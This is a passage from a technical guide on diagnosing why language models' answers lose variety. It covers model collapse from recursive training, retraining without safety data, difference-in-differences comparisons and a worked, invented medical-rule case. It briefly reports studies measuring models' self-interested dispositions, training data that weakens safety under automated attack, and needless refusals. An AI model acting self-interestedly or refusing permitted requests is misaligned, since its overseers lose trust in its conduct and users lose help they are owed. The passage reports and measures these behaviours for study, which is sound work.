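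The two groups disagree more substantially about remedies. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to take fine-tuning answers from more models, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse fine-tuning data would solve the problem. The variety of Instruct's answers rose during fine-tuning, which favours the advice from Karouzos and colleagues. But Instruct still ended up slightly narrower than Think, and Karouzos and colleagues themselves suspect that better data would delay the collapse more than prevent it. To settle the question, someone would need to train two models that differ only in how many models supplied their fine-tuning answers, which neither group did.

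### Retraining without the suspected data

The strongest test of a suspected cause is to remove it and train again. A developer that suspects its safety data caused the narrowing can retrain from the last checkpoint before it added that data, leaving the data out and keeping everything else the same. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, the developer has to leave the data out of both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, or DPO may reintroduce the narrowing.

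The developer also needs a third model, trained after removing an equal number of random examples, because shrinking a dataset can change a model regardless of which examples are removed. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this control in its study of training examples that weaken a model's safety. Removing the examples its method identified lowered a small Qwen model's score under an automated attack from 47.7 to 37.0, where lower is safer. Removing random examples raised the score from 47.7 to 52.0, which greatly strengthens the evidence that the identified examples weakened the model's safety.

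If $V_{-s}$ is the effective number of answers without the safety data and $V_{-r}$ the number without random examples, the effect of the safety data is

$$V_{-s}-V_{-r}$$

Suppose the original model gives 2.0 effective metaphors for time, the model trained without safety data gives 2.9, and the model trained without random examples gives 2.8. If we compared only the first two, we would attribute a loss of 0.9 to the safety data. But removing random examples also raises the number by 0.8, so the loss attributable to the safety data is 0.1.

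The developer should calculate this separately for the named requests, the look-alikes and the unrelated requests. If even the metaphors become varied again, the safety data had made them less varied, although it has little to do with metaphors.

The open projects have run part of this test. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports the results of repeating the supervised fine-tuning of its 8-billion-parameter model without safety data.

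| Test | With safety data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The developers call safety "orthogonal" to other skills, meaning that adding or removing it has little effect on them. They also found that pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones helped prevent needless refusals. But they measured ability rather than variety, so their result makes broad damage from the safety data less likely but doesn't rule out a loss of variety.

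The remaining 74.7 is still well above the 43.5 and 47.8 scored by two other 8-billion-parameter models in the same comparison, which were trained on different data. Much of Tulu 3's caution probably came from its general examples, many of which GPT-4o had written. Deleting the files marked "safety" therefore doesn't fully remove a safety policy.

The Olmo 3 developers did the reverse and added safety data to a smaller mixture. The average score fell from 29.0 to 27.0 in one experiment and rose from 39.2 to 40.9 in another. In the second, the open-ended chat score rose from 19 to 33, but the starting mixture consisted of reasoning problems, so almost any conversational examples might have raised it. They did not measure variety in these experiments either.

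The missing measurement would require sampling the finished models on a few hundred archived prompts, which takes little compute compared with training them. Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller Tulu 3 model took 32 processors six hours, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 64 processors 50 hours. A developer should repeat each training run with several random seeds, because three runs of the larger model that differed only in seed had average scores from 70.0 to 72.6.

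### When the developer releases no checkpoints

Most companies release neither their training data nor their intermediate checkpoints, but some publish a base model alongside the finished one. Comparing the two can show that post-training narrowed the answers, but not which stage did it. An outsider should prompt the base model in several ways, including as an assistant, because a single prompt can make its answers look either varied or collapsed. If the finished model's most common answer already dominates under most of those prompts, ordinary amplification during post-training can explain the narrowing, and there is no need to assume a deliberate policy.

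An outsider with access only to the finished model can still test whether a suspected cause can produce the effect. They can adapt Bhatia and colleagues' design by fine-tuning an open base model on public data that resemble the suspected cause, then checking whether the same prompts narrow in the same direction. They need to save checkpoints often, because in that study the shift towards neutrality was nearly complete before a tenth of the training was over. A match makes the explanation plausible for the company's model, though another cause could have produced the same pattern there.

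The company can establish more than any outside experiment can, without handing over its model. An assessor can send it the three archived sets of prompts and ask for the share of refusals and the effective number of real answers for each prompt at the end of each training stage. The assessor should also ask at which stages the company introduced the safety and style data. The assessor should choose the prompts, because the company could leave out the ones that narrowed most, and should keep some back until the company has fixed its sampling settings.

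## Testing for losses that build up over generations

Checkpoints show what happened during one model version's training, but a version can also inherit a loss from text that earlier models wrote. This is known as model collapse, and it can happen even when no policy or rater preference causes it.

### How a rare answer disappears

Suppose the first version gives a certain answer 0.1% of the time, and the developer draws 1,000 answers from it to train the second. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the answer at all is

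$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If the second version learns exactly each answer's share of its training data, it will never give the missing answer. Neither will the third, unless outside data restores it. An answer that survives the first round faces a similar risk in the next. If every generation trains on 1,000 answers from the one before, the risks are roughly as follows.

| Share in the first version | Gone after one generation | Gone after ten |
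|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 84% |
| 1% | Under 0.01% | 18% |
| 10% | Practically never | Practically never |

The risk of losing an answer depends on its expected number of copies in the sample, which is its share multiplied by the sample size. An answer with a 0.1% share is safe in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, but it could easily be missing from a fine-tuning set of 1,000 model-written examples, where the expected number is one.

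Random sampling doesn't lower the average share of rare answers, so if 84% of them have disappeared after ten generations, the survivors must be about six times as common, on average, as they were at the start. Survival is random, so two chains that start from the same model will keep different rare answers. Preference tuning is more predictable because it tends to promote the same answers each time.

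Developers may also generate training text at a low temperature or keep only the best-rated samples. In that case the model's text contains rare answers less often than its own training data did. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes each training set as a mixture, with a share $\lambda$ of model-written text and $1-\lambda$ of human text. Suppose an answer has a share $q$ in human text, and each model writes it at only $c$ times the share it saw in training. Over many generations, the answer's share of the training set settles at

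$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,q}{1-\lambda c}$$

With a $c$ of 0.5, the answer keeps 95% of its original share if a tenth of the training text is model-written, 67% if half is, and 18% if nine tenths are. It disappears only if none of the training text is human-written. When half the text is model-written, three quarters of the fall happens in the first generation, so a loss that soon levels off may still come from recursive training.

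This arithmetic simplifies a model to a table of shares. A neural network can often compose an answer absent from its training data out of other things it has learned, so the arithmetic probably fits arbitrary facts and rare words better than it fits metaphors.

### Keeping the original data

The best-known early results are from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that a chain like the one above, with no outside data, eventually settles on a single answer and never leaves it. They define early collapse as the stage when a model loses information about the tail of the original distribution, and late collapse as the stage when its output has little resemblance to that distribution.

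The experiment used OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. Each model continued every passage in the training set, and the next model trained on the continuations. When none of the original text was kept, later models became worse at predicting real articles. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, they became only slightly worse. However, the models in this second setup also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original text may not be the only reason they did better. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, and this probably sped up the loss of rare text.

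Later generations also wrote text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Errors like this can hide a shrinking tail unless an assessor filters for quality.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to their old data instead of replacing it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, and each generation produced a new dataset as large as the original. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the earlier stories as well. All-synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though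 more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain this result.

They also proved the difference for a simple linear model. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error. Under accumulation, generation $i$ learns from a pool $i$ times as large, only part of which is new, and adds $1/i^2$ as much error. The totals below are in units of the first generation's error.

| Training data | Error after ten generations | In the long run |
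|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data replace the old | 10 | Grows without limit |
| A growing set, all of it newly synthetic | 2.9 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| Everything accumulates | 1.5 | Stays below 1.65 |

A model can lose rare answers even when its error stays bounded, because average error depends mostly on common content. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces, the models still varied major features such as gender but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. Accumulation keeps every original example but can dilute them. If an answer appears once in 1,000 human examples and nine synthetic sets of the same size all miss it, it ends up as one example in 10,000. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can do worse than one trained on the real data alone.

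GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used as the original data, so the language experiments don't show whether accumulation protects the rarer parts of human writing.

### Which language goes first

The best evidence on which parts of language are lost first comes from *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). The researchers trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, each with seven billion parameters, through ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original base model as the next generation. They tracked 50 grammatical constructions in the English text, sorted by frequency into four groups. In the LLaMA-2 chain, the rarest group kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common group kept 88%.

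Rare irregular verbs went early too. By the third generation "wrung" had given way to "wringed", while "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

The correlation between a construction's frequency and how long it survived was 0.73, so frequency accounts for only about half of the variation in survival. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while purely structural constructions, such as simple transitive sentences, lasted 8.7. An assessor should therefore expect recursive training generally to remove rare items first, but not in strict order of frequency.

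### Fresh starts and inherited weights

Guo and colleagues restarted from the same base model each time, but a developer may instead continue training the previous version. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches over 50 generations of OPT-125M. Each generation trained only on the previous generation's output, which was 1,000 short continuations of technical documents.

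They gave every generation the same prompts and converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers. To measure the spread of the answers they used

$$\log|G|=\sum_{j=1}^{384}\ln\lambda_j$$

where each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ of the table $G$ measures the spread in one direction. The Vendi score also uses eigenvalues, but a sum of logarithms gives the narrowest directions much more influence, so this measure reacts strongly when small differences between answers vanish.

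After 50 generations, the measure had fallen by 151 with fresh restarts and by 1,537 with inherited weights. If these drops are divided evenly among the 384 directions, each direction keeps about 67% of its original spread with restarts and about 2% with inherited weights.

Gu and colleagues' results for individual generations show that most of the decline with restarts came early, although the paper describes it as gradual. The measure was down by 139 after five generations and by 159 after eight, then fluctuated without a clear further fall. With inherited weights, it was down by 127 after five generations, about the same as with restarts, and the two chains separated only later. The chain with inherited weights was also erratic. Its measure was down by 1,674 at generation 33, by only 305 at generation 35 and by more than 2,000 at generation 40.

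The final tenfold difference is therefore little evidence about a commercial lineage with four or five versions. Over that span, the experiment gives no reason to expect inherited weights to do more damage than fresh restarts. The experiment also trained only on 1,000 short synthetic texts, which is far more extreme than anything a developer is likely to do for a whole model.

### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

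Running a long chain of generations for every possible mixture of real and synthetic data would take a lot of computation. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to forecast the result from single generations. They trained small generators for six rounds, using 128 examples per round, some real and the rest from the previous generator. They counted a chain as failed if the most typical members of a rare group fell below half their original share.

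The researchers forecast the risk of failure in two steps. They first used short pilot runs and separate one-generation training runs to see how a generator responds to different numbers of rare examples. They then used probability theory to calculate how likely each number of rare examples was in the next training set, and repeated the calculation six times to get the risk of failure. They fixed their forecasts before running the full chains used to check them.

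On simple two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine kinds of generator. It was 16.4 points for a tenth, which produced more outliers each round, so its first generation did not predict its sixth well. The researchers tested no language models, but this problem is a serious obstacle to forecasting for commercial ones, whose developers change the training method with nearly every version.

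They also used small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common group and bags as the rarer group, at 20%. In some chains, they added random noise to the synthetic pictures before reusing them.

| Synthetic share | Noise added | Chains that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | No | 42% |
| 44% | No | 9% |
| 44% | Yes | 35% |
| 12.5% | Yes | 8% |

Failures increased with the synthetic share, with or without noise. The noise also had a large effect, so the risk doesn't depend on the synthetic share alone.

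In the noisy chains with a 44% synthetic share, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags after six rounds, although typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share and ambiguous pictures had filled the gap. An assessor who counts how many stories are "in dialect" could easily make a similar mistake, because the count may hold steady while dialect words disappear and a few dropped letters replace them. It is safer to list specific words, facts and images in advance and look for each one.

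### What to look for in a real lineage

These experiments suggest how recursive loss should differ from the other causes of narrowing.

| Evidence | Recursive training | Refusal or style policy | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that go first | Rare ones, on any topic | Those the policy covers, common or rare | Rarer ones, where answers are about equally good |
| Successive base models | Narrower, if the loss came through pretraining | Unchanged, unless the policy filtered pretraining data | Unchanged |
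| More model-written training text | Larger loss | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Timing | No link to policy dates | Starts with the version that applied the policy | Follows changes in the tuning method |

Testing for the loss of rare answers requires two samples from the old version, because a second sample will miss some of the rare answers in the first even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the old version gives each of 200 rare answers with a probability of 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 126 of them, and a second sample of the same size will miss about 46 of those 126 by chance. If a sample of that size from the new version misses 80, only about 34 of the losses need another explanation.

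The assessor should then compare answers of similar rarity on different topics. If 60% of the rare answers about elections have disappeared but only 10% of equally rare answers about cooking have, a policy is a more likely cause than recursion. The requests should also be of similar kinds, because creative prompts tended to lose more spread than neutral ones in Gu and colleagues' restarted chain, even though no policy was involved.

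If a model loses its rarest answers first, the cause could be recursive training or preference tuning, since typicality bias in preference tuning also affects rare answers most. The assessor can separate the two by comparing successive base models, which haven't gone through preference tuning. As before, the assessor should prompt each base model in several styles.

A loss that is absent from base models may still come from training on model-written text, because developers also use such text in fine-tuning. Parikh found a possible example in OLMo 3.1 32B. Asked to pick any word, the base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it did so in 27 of 198. "Serendipity" is also the most common answer to that prompt across 105 models. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and in some of those a simulated random-word tool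 returns it. Parikh calls the link a correlation. Retraining without those examples would test whether it is causal.

Timing is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a new version usually brings new data, tuning and policies at once. A recovery is more informative, because recursive training cannot restore an answer that has disappeared from both the model and its data. If rare answers return in the next version, either new data supplied them or the earlier version had only suppressed them.

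### Convergence between providers

Two studies of released models seem to provide the long-term evidence that a single comparison lacks. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models suggested unusual uses for ten everyday objects and answered the 100 open-ended questions that Jiang and colleagues had used. Among models released around the same time, the researchers measured how much different providers' answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

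The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the open-ended questions. To check that no single model produced the trend, the study repeatedly picked one model at random to represent each provider in each period. The distance fell in all 1,000 repetitions. The smaller fall could still partly reflect shared style or length, which the study didn't control for.

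Even if models from different providers really have become more alike, it doesn't follow that any one lineage has narrowed. Suppose one company's model always compares time to a river and another's always compares it to a loom. If both later use each image half the time, they have become more alike, but each model's effective number of images has risen from 1 to 2. If the change were reversed, each model would narrow while the two became less alike. Patel and colleagues compared only models from different providers and took one answer per prompt from each, so their data can't be used to measure how much any one model's answers to the same prompt vary.

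They use the release date as a stand-in for everything that changed between generations, including training data, architecture and post-training. The share of model-written text on the web probably rose over the same three years, but so did the amount of post-training, and the selection of providers also changed. They also say they can't tell whether companies trained on each other's output or on the same data. The trend is compatible with recursive training but doesn't support it over the other explanations.

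Parikh's one-word census follows individual lineages more closely. For each of the 105 models, it measures in bits how improbable the model's answers are given the answers of all the others. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Across six major providers, answers became somewhat more conventional with each release, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from chance once small models and flagships were compared separately. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several newer Claude models became less conventional.

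A model can give unconventional answers without giving varied ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 bits, the lowest in the census, and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. But when each model answered a prompt eight times, the number of different answers was 15% of the total for Opus 4.5 and 19% for Sonnet 5.5, where 12.5% would mean the same answer every time. Sonnet 5.5 had mostly switched to less common favourite answers, so a developer who took its higher score as a recovery of variety would be largely mistaken.

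### Control lineages and the missing data share

A control lineage, a comparable series of models that did not undergo the policy change in question, helps to separate that change from whatever else happened over the same period. If $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the effective numbers of answers before and after the change, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the control's numbers for the same dates, the estimated effect is

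$$\frac{N_1/N_0}{C_1/C_0}$$

Suppose variety falls from 6 to 3 in the lineage with the new policy and from 6 to 4.5 in the control. The ratio of the final values is 3/4.5, or 0.67, so the policy may have removed a third of the variety, not half. This estimate assumes that both lineages would have changed in the same proportion without the policy, which the assessor can check against earlier versions.

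The best controls share as much training history as possible. Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census, v3-0324 and v3.2, descend from the same base model. v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, and v3.2 did so in 7. DeepSeek didn't pretrain v3.2 from scratch, so the difference must come from training after the shared base. Both models also had synthetic reasoning text somewhere in their ancestry, so using such text doesn't by itself make a model repetitive.

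A control from another company is much less useful for detecting recursion. Both companies probably train on a web that contains a growing amount of model-written text, so any loss from that source appears in both lineages and cancels out in the ratio. Measuring the recursive effect would require a control series trained on a smaller share of synthetic data, but developers seldom publish that share, so outsiders can rarely identify such a series.

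Developers may not know how much model-written text is in their training data. They can count the examples they generated deliberately, but not the model-written pages in a web crawl. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting such text, notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated.

An assessor can still ask for the figures the developer has: how much text from its own earlier models and from other companies' models it used at each training stage, what temperature and filters produced that text, and whether the original human data stayed in the mixture. The developer can also run the missing experiment on a small scale by training several small models on the same amount of text, with synthetic shares of, say, 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, and testing each for a fixed list of rare words and facts. If the losses grow with the synthetic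 share and match those in the released lineage, recursive training becomes a credible explanation. If the small models lose nothing even at 75%, the developer should look first at its filters and post-training.

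## Reaching a verdict: a worked case

No single test identifies the cause of a narrowing, so an assessor has to combine several. The following case and its numbers are invented.

A developer publishes a rule that its chatbot should not recommend treatments or doses to individual users and should refer them to a doctor or pharmacist. A month later, the developer replaces version A of the chatbot's model with version B. Before the switch, an assessor archived three sets of 60 prompts. The first set contains requests the rule covers, such as which painkiller a user with a stomach ulcer should take. The second contains harmless look-alikes, such as how doctors treated gout in the 1700s. The third contains unrelated, open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor for time.

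The assessor draws 50 answers to each prompt from each version with the same settings, counts all referrals to a doctor as one kind of answer, and averages the effective number of answers over each set of prompts. The assessor also tests two versions from a control lineage whose developer introduced no such rule.

| Prompts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the rule names | 4.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
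| Harmless look-alikes | 4.2 | 2.5 | −1.7 |
| Unrelated requests | 5.0 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Unrelated requests, acceptable answers only | 4.0 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Unrelated requests, control lineage | 5.1 | 4.9 | −0.2 |

An average over the three sets, which falls from 4.4 to 2.5, would hide the narrowing on requests unrelated to medicine.

### Checking the falls against chance

The assessor first needs to know how much the score varies when the model has not changed. Kaplan (2026) measured this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Across 40 model configurations, the share of answers without self-interested behaviour typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples.

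Kaplan asked most questions in six wordings but treated each question as one piece of evidence, because answers to paraphrases are correlated. If the assessor's 60 prompts were ten prompts in six wordings each, they would count as ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each question, which usually gives a more precise result than comparing their averages.

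Suppose the standard error of the change on the unrelated set is 0.15 in each lineage. The smallest change that a standard test would detect four times out of five is 2.8 standard errors, or 0.42. Version B's fall of 1.2 is far larger than that. The control's fall of 0.2 could be chance, but its 90% interval runs from a rise of 0.05 to a fall of 0.45, so the assessor can't assume the control stayed the same.

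The assessor should also repeat the test with step-by-step reasoning switched off, if the provider allows it. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The first model gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest less often than the copy, by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which could be chance, and by 30 points with reasoning off. Kaplan measured the models' conduct, not the variety of their answers, but reasoning might hide a narrowing in the same way.

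### Difference in differences

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy by comparing the change in a group that adopted it with the change in a group that did not. This method is called difference in differences. If $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the effective numbers for versions A and B on the unrelated set, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the control's, the estimate is

$$(N_1-N_0)-(C_1-C_0)=(3.8-5.0)-(4.9-5.1)=-1.0$$

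The net fall is therefore 1.0. It depends on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that without the changes specific to version B, its lineage would also have fallen by 0.2, from 5.0 to 4.8. Nobody can observe what would have happened without those changes, so the assessor has to argue for the assumption.

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that researchers often leave a second assumption unstated, that the policy had no effect before it began. A developer can easily violate this assumption by training towards a rule before publishing the rule, as OpenAI did with safe completions. If version A had already learned part of the medical rule, the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

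Even if both assumptions hold, 1.0 is the combined effect of the medical rule and everything else that changed in this lineage but not in the control, which may include new preference data, new fine-tuning examples and a new reward model.

The assessor can check whether earlier versions of the two lineages moved in parallel, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences. They describe a more cautious approach that assumes the trends diverge no more after the change than before it. If the two lineages' changes never differed by more than 0.3 in earlier releases, the net fall is between 0.7 and 1.3, before allowing for sampling error.

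With only one lineage on each side, more prompts would make each version's score more precise but wouldn't show how far two lineages normally drift apart. To measure that, the assessor needs several control lineages, and should then correct for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a method for comparing any number of models on the same questions.

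The result can also depend on the scale. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that trends can be parallel in absolute numbers but not in logarithms, or the reverse. Entropy is the logarithm of the effective number, so an assessor who compares entropies assumes equal proportional changes in the effective number. The choice of scale hardly matters in this case, because the two lineages started at nearly the same level and both scales predict 4.8 for version B. If the control had fallen from 20 to 16, subtraction would predict 1.0 for version B and a ratio would predict 4.0. The actual 3.8 would then be a large gain by subtraction and a small loss by ratio. It is best to choose controls with a similar starting level and report both calculations.

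### A separate verdict for each set

The verdict is policy narrowing for the requests the rule names. The developer published the rule before the release, the assessor used it to predict which prompts would get narrower answers, and version B nearly always refers the user to a doctor, as the rule requires. The verdict would be wrong if the control lineage had narrowed as much on the same prompts, or if training records showed that the answers narrowed before the developer added the rule's examples. It would also be wrong if the answers had converged on one painkiller, because the rule forbids recommending any.

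The verdict on the look-alikes is a side effect of policy, but the rule probably doesn't account for the whole fall. The unrelated requests kept 76% of their effective number. If the same general narrowing affected the look-alikes, they would have fallen from 4.2 to about 3.2 without the rule, so the rule would account for about 0.7 of the total fall of 1.7. The assessor can check this by reading the answers. If version B tells people who ask about the history of gout to see a doctor, the rule has spread too far. If it gives the same historical remedy every time, general narrowing is a better explanation. If an internal version of the rule covers historical questions, the verdict changes to policy narrowing.

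The verdict on the unrelated requests is that the answers narrowed in a way the rule does not explain. Removing bad answers accounts for some of the narrowing, but the effective number of acceptable answers still fell by 0.7. If that number fell by 0.2 in the control, the net fall would be 0.5.

The assessor then asks version B for less usual answers, without naming any. This brings back four fifths of the kinds of acceptable answer that had disappeared, so those had only been suppressed. The remaining fifth may have been lost, so the assessor should try other wordings and check that version A can still produce the missing kinds in response to the same requests.

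This third verdict is the least secure, because the assessor has ruled out one explanation without establishing another. Mode collapse from preference tuning is a likely cause, but the assessor would need checkpoints to confirm it. A style rule that asks for plain, conventional wording could change the verdict to policy narrowing. If retraining without the medical examples restored the metaphors, the narrowing would be a side effect of the medical rule after all. If a fresh sample from version A scored 4.0 instead of 5.0, most of the fall would have been due to chance.

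### What each result favours

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for analysts, recommends making a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, to see which items help tell the hypotheses apart. A fall in the overall diversity score is compatible with all six causes of narrowing, so it doesn't favour any of them. The results below are more useful for telling them apart.

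| Result | Favours | Leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier published rule names the prompts that narrowed | Policy narrowing | Whether training on the rule caused it |
| Look-alikes narrow more than unrelated prompts, towards the rule's refusal | Side effect of policy | Whether the developer foresaw it |
| Unrelated prompts narrow towards an old favourite | Mode collapse | Which training stage caused it |
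| The fall disappears among acceptable answers | Removal of wrong answers | What happened on items the test excluded |
| The fall disappears with equal settings or a better measure | Artefact of measurement | Whether users still see less variety |
| A control lineage falls as far | A cause that both lineages share | Which cause |
| Missing answers return on request | Suppression | Whether the developer intended it |
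| Missing answers do not return | Loss, or a hard rule | Whether light retraining would restore them |
| The fall starts when the developer adds the rule's data | Policy narrowing or its side effect | What else changed at that stage |
| Retraining without the rule's data restores variety | Policy narrowing or its side effect | Whether the developer wanted the effect |
| Rare answers fade from successive base models | Model collapse | Whether a data filter removed them |

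These results differ in strength. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) classifies evidence in political science by what passing or failing a test implies for an explanation. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates an explanation, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms an explanation, but failing only weakens it. A "straw in the wind" test makes an explanation slightly more or less likely.

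Policy narrowing requires that answers narrowed on the named requests, since otherwise the policy would have nothing to explain (a hoop test). If the narrowing disappears when the model is retrained without the rule's data, that is nearly conclusive evidence that the rule caused it (close to a smoking gun), provided that the developer also removes an equal number of random examples for comparison. A release date that matches the rule's date is only weak evidence (a straw in the wind).

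### Results from the same prompts

An assessor may want to express the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one explanation, $H$, divided by its probability under a rival, $H'$. For two results,

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid H')}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid H')}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,H')}$$

The last factor uses the probability of the second result given the first. Multiplying two separate likelihood ratios instead is correct only if the results are independent under both explanations.

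Suppose the average distance between answers falls in 90% of cases where a model has lost ideas and in 30% of cases where it has only adopted a new house style. A fall then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of lost ideas. Suppose the same is true of the Vendi score. Both scores are computed from the same embeddings of the same answers, so multiplying their ratios to get 9 may count the same evidence twice. If one score nearly always falls when the other does, whichever explanation is true, the second adds almost no evidence and the joint ratio stays close to 3.

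The invented case has the same problem, because the total fall, the fall among acceptable answers and the list of missing answers all depend on the same 3,000 answers from version A. If that sample was unusually varied, all three would suggest narrowing. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) suggests treating correlated evidence as one joint event, so the assessor should make a single judgment about the three results together. A fresh sample from version A would help check whether the first was unusually varied, and new prompts would test whether the finding extends beyond the original 60. The policy documents and training records add more independent evidence because they come from other sources.

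Assuming independence can also understate the evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) describes a DNA analysis in which possible differences between subpopulations made the markers dependent. Multiplying the six markers' likelihood ratios gives less than 200, while the exact joint calculation gives 302.

### Common errors

Choosing prompts after seeing the results makes false alarms more likely. If an assessor tries 20 prompt sets on two identical models, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Selection also exaggerates real effects. Kaplan chose two kinds of behaviour because they had changed most in a pilot, then wrote new questions for them. The fall on self-interest was about 18 points in the pilot and 12 with the new questions.

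In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose committing to the prompts and analysis before the next model exists. They took two tasks with no real effect and looked for set-ups that produced a false one. These false effects failed to reappear on the next model in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other. Committing in advance therefore prevents most such errors, but not all.

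The commitment should cover how to count refusals. Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that identifying refusals by keywords instead of with a model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Researchers who follow the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also disclose how many versions of their prompts they tried. An assessor can still search widely for unexpected changes, as *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does, but should then use fresh prompts to confirm any that turn up.

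**A policy document is not proof of cause.** OpenAI's usage policies, updated on 29 October 2025, bar users from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. CTV News' headline, *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*, presented the update as a change in the chatbot's answers. OpenAI told the broadcaster that the terms were not new, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that the company said the model's behaviour had not changed.

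Such terms can have a purpose unrelated to training. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes them as a way to shift liability to users. If medical answers had become less varied that week, the new wording would have seemed an obvious explanation, but it could easily have been wrong. An assessor with archived prompts could have tested OpenAI's denial, which is not itself a measurement.

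**Treating recovery as proof of intent.** Four fifths of the missing answers return on request, but this doesn't show that the developer deliberately chose a new default and kept the alternatives available. Answers lost by accident often return too, as Zhang and colleagues showed with verbalized sampling.

It is a mistake to force one cause on a mixed case, because rival explanations don't always exclude each other, as Collier notes in a 2019 addendum. Suppose the developer of version B retrains it with every combination of the medical examples and its new preference data. The effective number on the look-alikes is 4.2 with neither, 3.9 with only the medical examples, 3.2 with only the preference data and 2.5 with both.

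Removing the medical examples from version B restores 0.7, or 41% of the fall. Removing the preference data restores 1.4, or 82%. The shares add up to more than 100% because part of the narrowing happens only when both causes are present. Luo, Deng and colleagues discuss the same problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026), using the case of a worker with lung cancer who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. One of their rules divides responsibility equally when both causes are active. If the joint part of the narrowing is split equally, 0.5 is attributed to the medical examples and 1.2 to the preference data. The equal split is a convention, so the assessor should report all four effective numbers.

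### What the report should contain

Two reporting standards for AI tests cover much of what a reader needs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks how evaluators standardised their comparisons between versions and accounted for uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks for the exact model version and for the link between the results and the conclusion. It also recommends giving sensitive details to an independent third party instead of publishing them. For a suspected narrowing, the report should contain:

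- the exact model versions, test dates and settings, including the system prompt, chat template, temperature, top-p and reasoning mode
- the policy documents, with their exact wording and dates
- the three prompt sets, the date the assessor archived them, and any prompts tried and dropped
- the rules for deciding which answers are the same, which are acceptable and which are refusals
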